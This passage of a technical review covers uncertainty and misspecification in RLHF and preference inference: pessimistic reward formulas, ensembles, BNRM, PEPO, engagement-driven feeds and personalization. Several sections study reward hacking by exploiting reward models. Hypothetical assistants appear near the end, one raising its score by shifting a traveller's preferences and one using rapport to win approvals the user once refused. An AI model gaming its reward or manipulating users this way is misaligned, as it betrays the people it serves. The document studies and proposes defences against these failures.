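E is the average over the possible rewards of one response. The formula assumes an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards to minimize the average reward plus λ times the divergence from the original distribution. When λ is very large, the adversary shifts almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. As λ approaches 0, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest reward. If the possible rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ² / (2λ), the variance penalty.

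Changing both minus signs to plus gives a formula with the opposite effect:

optimistic reward = λ × log E[exp(r / λ)]

For a Gaussian, this is μ + σ² / (2λ), which increases with variance. The exponential gets steeper as r rises, so a chance of a very high reward raises the value more than an equal chance of a very low one lowers it.

Suppose five reward models score a long response at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and a short one at 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6.

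| Rule | Long response | Short response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | Long |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.4 | Short |
| Mean − variance / (2λ), λ = 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Short |
| Cautious formula, λ = 1 | −0.42 | 1.5 | Short |
| Cautious formula, λ = 10 | 1.78 | 1.5 | Long |
| Optimistic formula, λ = 1 | 2.78 | 1.5 | Long |

Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic formula by treating exp(r / λ) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging that probability over the posterior. The bonus for uncertainty comes from this interpretation, not from Bayes' rule alone. Averaging the original RLHF objective over the posterior instead gives the plain mean reward, because that objective is linear in reward. Averaging the exponential would make overoptimization worse whenever the posterior is unreliable.

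The paper uses the same λ for the adversary and for the drift penalty, so the developer has one fewer setting to tune, but it acknowledges that the two have different roles and needn't be equal. The variance penalty can also produce scores that are far too low when λ is small. With λ = 0.1, it gives the long response a score of −23, although no model in the ensemble scored it below −2. The full formula gives −1.84. With only five models, the estimated variance also typically has an error of about 71%. The argument is theoretical. It explains what each rule assumes but doesn't show which one trains the best assistant.

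### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training and storing several large models is expensive. A cheaper option is to apply the Laplace approximation to the reward model's last layer, which turns a list of features z into a score. The score's uncertainty is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up how much the compared responses differed along each feature, plus a constant from the prior. Suppose 99 comparisons were between responses that differed by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. With a prior constant of 1 and equal weight for every comparison, a response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with only the second has an uncertainty of 1. These are the two errors in the earlier example, so the approximation would identify the response that is more likely to be overrated.

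*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure of distance. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of features, keeping mainly what predicts human preference. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the starting model's responses in this compressed space, so training can penalize the distance. The paper proves that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

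Distributional reward models are trained to output a range of possible rewards for each response, for example as a mean and a variance. The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) of Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describes a response by hidden factors θ and gives each factor a weight Φ that is the same for all responses:

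r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

The factors and weights are uncertain and can't be negative. Their priors push most of them close to zero, so a superficial feature such as length should contribute little unless the data strongly support it.

### Pessimism over a confidence set

A more systematic kind of caution considers whole reward functions. The developer collects every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well into a confidence set C, and chooses the policy that maximizes

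min over r in C of [average reward under r] − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

This can be less cautious than taking the lowest score for each response separately. Suppose C contains two reward functions. One scores responses X, Y and Z at 3, 0 and 1, and the other scores them at 0, 3 and 1. Their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1, which favours Z. But a policy that writes X half the time and Y half the time has an average reward of 1.5 under both functions, so it is better than Z in the worst case.

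Barla and colleagues bring a similar idea to DPO with a method called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains one policy on each, and gives each response a probability based on the lowest that any of the policies gives it. If two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling these gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the response that both policies consider plausible comes out ahead. (The full method also applies a correction for each prompt.)

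The paper proves that PEPO can compete with any policy whose usual responses are well represented in the data. Ordinary DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every possible response, including ones a good policy would never produce. The proof applies only when the prompts and responses form a finite table, which is far from how people use language models.

### What recent experiments found

In PEPO's tests, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while an ensemble of two or three policies was enough for PEPO's to level off instead. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 87.2% with Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization.

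*RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble, a last-layer Laplace method, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied scores. The Laplace method did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one of the three training datasets. The size of the starting model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. The study didn't train any policies, so it can't show which uncertainty estimates prevent overoptimization.

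Duan and colleagues report the following accuracies (%) for Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, trained on 40,000 comparisons. The last three columns show results on data unlike the training set.

| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
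| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

On a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for BNRM. The gains were smaller with better starting models. For example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model improved from 93.1 to 93.6 on RewardBench.

The evidence that BNRM produces better assistants is weaker. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight benchmarks for two 8-billion-parameter language models trained with BNRM. But the individual scores it lists give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for nearly all of the 7.5. For the second model, four of the five competing methods have higher averages than BNRM when calculated the same way. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses, preferring the BNRM-trained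 model in 51% of their judgements and the untrained one in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not that it helped more than training with a standard reward model would have.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble's disagreement shows only the errors its members don't share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. For an ensemble of n models,

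variance of the average's error = ρ + (1 − ρ) / n
expected variance between models = 1 − ρ

With five models and ρ = 0, the average has a typical error of 0.45 and the models differ by about 1. With ρ = 0.9, the models differ by only 0.32, so the ensemble looks more certain, but the typical error rises to 0.96. In the earlier example, if the fifth model had also scored the long response at 3, every cautious rule in the table would have chosen it.

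Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied why reward models share errors. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more and tended to overrate the same responses.

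Ensembles built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in later training, and both worked better than a single model. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because the models in an ensemble made similar errors. Summaries became too long when training rewarded quality and too short when it rewarded factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

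Adding more models of the same kind won't fix this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the average error-prone model would produce. That policy is right if the models' errors cancel out, which they don't when all the models overrate long answers. A confidence set has the same weakness when every reward function in it relies on the same pretrained features.

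### Disagreement between people

The uncertainty so far has been about a single reward function, but annotators can also want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' preferences gives the two responses nearly the same score, which suits neither user.

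Suppose half of users value the formal response at 1 and the casual one at 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Everyone values a neutral response at 0.4. After a million comparisons, an ensemble would estimate with near certainty that the formal and casual responses are equally good. This estimate would be correct for the average value, 0.5, but it wouldn't reveal that every user strongly prefers one of them.

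Siththaranjan and colleagues call such unrecorded differences hidden context. They showed that pooled training in effect ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives, as in the Borda count voting rule. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, as it did for the travellers in the response-time example. Their remedy makes the disagreement visible. *RewardUQ* groups it with models that predict a mean and a variance. It would give the formal and casual responses a variance of 0.25 each and the neutral response a variance of zero.

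If the system subtracts half of that variance, as a cautious rule might, the formal and casual responses each score 0.375 and the neutral response scores highest at 0.4, so every user gets a mediocre answer. Asking the user which style they prefer would be worth up to 0.5, so caution is a poor response to disagreement when the system can learn the user's preference.

### Reward models for individual users

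A user-specific reward model makes it possible to use the answer. One common design, described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), gives each user a weighted mix of shared reward functions:

r_user(x, y) = w₁V₁(x, y) + w₂V₂(x, y) + … + wₖVₖ(x, y)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With two functions, one for price and one for location, this is the hotel formula. The developer learns the functions V from all the annotators, and the system then has to learn only a few weights for each new user. In the example above, the million pooled comparisons gave no information about a user's type, but if users choose with β = 5, a single choice by that user between the formal and casual responses identifies it with 99.3% probability.

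Variational preference learning, introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, is more flexible. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes it as using a network to compress a user's past choices into a probability distribution over a latent vector. A reward model can then take this vector as input, much as VISTA used one to adapt a language model's answers. The factorization method with the formal and casual users also tracks uncertainty, within the weighted-mix design.

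Personal reward models don't require a separate language model for each user. A shared language model can write several responses and the user's reward model can pick one, or the reward model can steer the wording as the language model writes (*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, 2026).

The main practical obstacle is data, because learning the shared functions requires annotators who differ in the relevant ways and several comparisons from each of them. Many datasets don't record who made which choice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses this harder case, in which the system has to infer individual rewards without knowing which comparisons came from the same person. For evaluation, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' histories and preferences, because a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence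 that a model can tell users apart.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reports that the original version of RLHF collected labels for the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, but that this made performance worse in some tasks.

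The paper's own method uses a last-layer Laplace approximation. The current policy writes several responses, and the system picks one by Thompson sampling. It then picks a second response to compare with it, favoring one that has a high score or makes the outcome of the comparison especially uncertain. The parameter α sets the balance between these two criteria.

With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted preferences with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Random guessing would score 50%. All five values of α did better than random pairs in both tests, which is encouraging, but the model had only 70 million parameters and the preference labels came from another reward model. The random-pair baseline got slightly worse with more data, so chance probably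 accounts for part of the larger gap.

A reward model trained on selected labels can still be overoptimized. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline for selecting which preference labels to collect, and warns that the pipeline may amplify biases in the prompts, annotators or automated judges. It adds that stronger reward models may increase the risk of overoptimization.

Disagreement between annotators also complicates the choice of questions. If half of them prefer the formal response, uncertainty sampling with a pooled model will keep requesting labels for that pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, therefore treats choosing the annotator as part of choosing the question. In this case, another label from an annotator with no recorded choices would add almost nothing, but one from an annotator whose other choices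 are recorded would help show which preferences go together.

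## When behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

Bayes' rule can only compare the hypotheses the designer included in the model. The model is misspecified if none of them fits the user, either because the true utility function is missing or because the response model is wrong. The posterior then concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the user's behaviour, and becomes as narrow as it would if that hypothesis were correct.

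Suppose a traveller's true weight on price is 0.5, but sale banners tempt them to click on cheap hotels, so their clicks point to a weight of 0.6 on average. Each click gives a reading of the weight with random noise of standard deviation 1. An assistant that starts from a flat prior and allows for the noise, but not for the banners, will typically end up here:

| Observations | Posterior | 95% interval | Includes the true weight? |
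|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.80 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.6 ± 0.01 | 0.58 to 0.62 | No |

Beyond about 400 observations, the interval excludes the true weight more than half the time. The assistant also underestimates the loss from a mistake. Hotels A and C tie at w = 0.6, and the expected decision loss from booking either is about 0.04 after 100 observations and 0.004 after 10,000. The traveller's actual loss if the assistant books A is 0.1 in both cases. A rule that stops asking questions once the expected loss is small would stop because of the misleading clicks.

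Some kinds of misspecification are easier to detect. Suppose a traveller who is indifferent between A and B picks A 80 times out of 100 because it comes first in the list. The assistant considers the usual three values of w, with β = 5. It ends up 98.8% sure that w is 0.8, although a traveller with that weight would pick A about 95 times. A traveller with w = 0.5 would be expected to pick A 50 times, which fits even worse.

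A "none of these" hypothesis can detect this problem. Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis under which the traveller picks A at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely, and gives it a prior probability of 1%. After 80 choices of A out of 100, its probability is above 99.9%. After 8 out of 10 it is only about 2%, so detecting the problem takes more choices than that. The hypothesis also specifies no utilities, so the assistant would still have to ask a different question or hand over the decision. It would not help with the sale banners either, because the clicks they cause look exactly like those of a traveller whose weight really is 0.6.

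### How much small errors in the user model matter

Every response model is somewhat wrong about people, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to large errors in the conclusions drawn from it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the noisily rational model tolerates many errors if the aim is only to find the best behaviour in the same environment. With unlimited data, it succeeds as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. A model that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no error.

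If the inferred reward function must also rank all other courses of behaviour correctly, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong β, which multiplies every reward by the same factor. (The hotel formula fixes the scale of utility, so there a wrong β can still distort w.)

Errors about how people value the future are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to a very wrong reward function. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 0.99 of its immediate value, but the system assumes 0.98. The inferred reward function might include a spurious bonus of 98 for entering a place and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. These cancel out at 0.98, so the system has no evidence against them. At the person's own rate they add up to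 −1, and if both were 1,000 times larger they would add up to −1,000. Small errors in the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes cause a similar problem.

Skalse and Abate also prove that people with very different reward functions can behave almost identically. But their measure of difference ignores the size of the rewards, so someone who slightly prefers hotel A and someone who slightly prefers hotel B count as opposites, even though neither would lose much by getting the wrong hotel. They suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid some of the problems. The hotel formula, for example, cannot include spurious bonuses. But a restriction only helps if the true reward function satisfies it.

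Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a disaster, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes and the inferred reward is still far off. But the construction places the person's deviations at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the likelihood has a single, sufficiently sharp peak, they prove that

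expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply the likelihood curves. In the sale-banner example, D is 0.005 and c is 1, so the limit is 0.01, which equals the square of the actual error, 0.1. Modelling half of the banners' effect would halve the error.

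In experiments by Hong and colleagues with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, the inferred reward gradually became less accurate as simulated people became more short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The closer the assumed model of human behaviour was to the players' pooled behaviour, the more accurate the inferred reward was.

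But each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, which leaves little room for the errors that Skalse and Abate describe. They also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. The optimistic result is therefore most relevant to systems that learn a few weights in a formula that is roughly right.

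### Modelling the mistakes

One remedy is a richer model of the user. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that people's irrationality harmed inference far more when the system wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it modelled the irrationality correctly. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes they considered both will infer that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to them.

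However, a system usually can't learn the bias from the same behaviour it uses to learn the preferences. If a user's clicks suggest a weight of 0.6, a true weight of 0.6 with no temptation explains them as well as a true weight of 0.5 that temptation raises by 0.1. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

A second kind of evidence can help. Suppose the assistant treats the shift as unknown, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its estimate of the weight then never gets more precise than 0.6 ± 0.2, however many clicks it collects. If it also receives 100 survey answers that average 0.5, with the same noise as clicks but no shift, the estimate becomes 0.52 ± 0.09. A small survey can therefore give a more precise estimate than any number of clicks, provided the survey has no bias of its own.

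### When more engagement means less utility

Social media platforms face this problem on a huge scale, because most of what they observe is engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

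In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user views one item at a time. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. Its interest survives each item with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the user would like to leave, but after each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next. On average,

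session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all. The table shows some examples with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.4 | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More compulsive | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
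| Even more compulsive | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 7 | 0 |
| More compulsive and more valuable | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |

Three of these changes lengthen the session from five items to six, but one raises utility to 2.4, another raises it to 3, and the third lowers it to 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even with a perfectly run experiment.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, maximizing engagement leaves the user with zero utility. Raising p lengthens sessions for as long as the user keeps visiting, so sessions are longest just before the user would quit. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

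The same thing can happen when compulsive content is also better content. If v is 1.4 + 0.8p, utility peaks at 3 when p is 0.5. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.84, where they average 10.4 items and utility is back to zero. The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but mistakes engagement for happiness.

### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter that tested how far engagement differs from what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices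 differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Extra time was therefore a misleading sign of what users wanted from political content, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not generalize.

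Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study in which 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, completed a survey about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The algorithmic feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow did reflect their stated values, according to a passage of the study quoted by 404 Media. This is evidence of a mismatch, but some of the conflicting posts may have been welcome, because people may want to read views they reject, for example to find out what their opponents are arguing.

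One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each user's twenty or so tweets according to their survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this side effect. The simulation had few tweets to choose from and couldn't show how people would react to such a feed over time.

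Another approach is to ask users about their values once instead of about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes asking users how they prioritize a set of basic values and building those priorities into the ranking. The team behind the study of X has made a browser extension that re-ranks feeds in a similar way. The study's first author, Ziv Epstein, warns that this is not a cure-all and could lead to feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes.

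Platforms rarely have survey answers from most of their users, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a few answers. Milli and colleagues describe one method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts stated preferences. Another method uses the timing of return visits, since returning is a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, users return whenever their utility is above zero, so return visits alone wouldn't distinguish a utility of 3 from one of 0.1.

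### Users who train the algorithm

People who know that their clicks affect future recommendations may choose what to click with that in mind. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Listening to the singer is enjoyable now, but it leads the music service to recommend more of the same.

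In Shirali's model, the reflective side decides whether to play a recommendation and the impulsive side determines for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it expects to keep people listening. Let the singer be worth r₁ to the user and calm music r₂, which is larger. Refusing the singer shows the algorithm what the user wants, but the user gives up r₁ each time. If the behaviour of other users pushes the algorithm strongly towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who looks ahead more than

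r₂ / (r₂ − r₁)

steps. With r₂ = 1, this is five steps if r₁ = 0.8 and 20 if r₁ = 0.95. Users with a shorter horizon play the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that they would rather have something else.

A button for showing disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it slightly annoys the user. Suppose that r₁ = 0.8, the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music, and pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 0.05. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.25. This result comes from mathematics rather than an experiment, and it assumes that users know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users behave.

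People also click for other people's benefit. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 had interacted with content or avoided it to influence other users' feeds. Some campaigns ask people to boost authors whom they believe an algorithm is suppressing. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such boosting can improve recommendations for a minority with unusual tastes. The boost has to be large enough for the system to detect the minority's preferences, but not so large that the system mistakes the helpers for members of the minority.

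They also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books boosted ten niche books. Recommendations improved for readers who preferred niche books, with little effect on overall accuracy. A real campaign would struggle to recruit such a large share of readers.

A system that treats strategic clicks as sincere will overestimate how much the helpers like the niche books. It could instead assume that users anticipate its response, as in the assistance games described earlier, but then it would misinterpret clicks from people who aren't thinking about the algorithm. A separate control that lets users tell the system what to recommend avoids some of this guesswork.

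### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Most of the methods so far assume that a user's utility function stays the same. Suppose an assistant has 100 observations that average 0.5, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the traveller's weight then jumps to 0.7. With a fixed-weight model, the estimate needs another 100 observations to move halfway to 0.7. If the model instead assumes the weight changes by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.02 after each observation, the estimate gets halfway in about 35. But the uncertainty then never falls below about ±0.14, however many observations the assistant collects.

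Preferences can also form during the interaction. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often form some of their preferences while making a decision, and they consider helping with this an important role for recommenders. A traveller who has never thought about noise may start to care about it when an assistant asks whether they would pay more for a quiet room. The question has then partly shaped the answer, and a different question might have led to a different booking.

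A system may even gain by changing what the user wants. Suppose an assistant is scored on the traveller's utility on each of ten trips, judged by the traveller's preferences at the time. The traveller starts with w = 0.5, but a first stay at A, together with repeated talk of bargains, would raise w to 0.8 for the remaining nine trips.

| Strategy | Total utility by preferences at the time | Total utility by original preferences |
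|---|---|---|
| Book C and leave w at 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Book A and shift w to 0.8 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

The assistant gets a higher score by making the traveller easier to please. If it planned only one trip ahead, it would book C, which is worth 0.6 on the first trip compared with 0.5 for A. The incentive to change the traveller therefore comes from planning beyond the first trip, although a short-sighted system can still change people by accident.

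It isn't obvious which column of the table should count. If the traveller had tried a cheap hotel and found that location mattered less than expected, most people would call that learning. A penalty on every change in preferences would discourage this kind of learning too.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing only shifts in users' preferences that fall outside a range the designer considers safe. This range could be based on how those preferences would have changed without the recommender. In the paper's simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

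The evidence that real feeds change people is mixed. Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents right after reading the algorithm's political tweets. But in experiments on Facebook and Instagram cited in the same paper, changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on such hostility over two weeks to three months. Those experiments couldn't measure slower effects, such as people learning to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them. It is also hard to say what people would want without interference. Even a chronological feed depends on whom a user follows, which the algorithm has also influenced.

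Assistants that talk with their users can also influence them by building rapport. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an assistant that must get a user's consent before acting, and that becomes so good at this that the user approves things they would once have refused, a problem that counting approvals would not reveal.

### Values that may not form a utility function

Spizzirri's main objection, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is more basic: values such as liberty, equality and loyalty have no common measure, so no utility function can represent them all. On this view, there are no right weights for better data to reveal.

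The traveller described earlier, who couldn't compare a hotel near their family with one near the sea, isn't simply indifferent. An indifferent traveller would choose whichever hotel was offered at a $10 discount. If this traveller still can't decide after the discount, no pair of utilities describes their attitude. The hotels can't have equal utility, because the discount would then break the tie, and neither can have the higher utility, because the traveller doesn't prefer either one.

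One response is to keep several separate scores and rule out only options that are worse on some score and better on none. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the difficulty. The system still has to choose among the remaining options by weighting the scores, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Asking works well for a hotel booking but isn't practical for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

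Viappiani and Boutilier call the utility-theoretic perspective a "methodological convenience". In their view, a system still needs methods for finding out what people prefer, whether those preferences existed beforehand or formed in the process. This defence is reasonable when a utility function only ranks a few hotels for one trip and the traveller can reject the result, but much weaker if the function is supposed to capture everything a person cares about.

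Spizzirri's position allows this limited use. The paper considers a fixed specification of values often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring, and criticises autonomous systems whose specification no longer changes. That criticism still partly applies to a Bayesian assistant. The assistant keeps revising the weights on price and location, but if the traveller starts to care about something else, such as how the hotel treats its staff, the formula cannot account for it until someone adds it.
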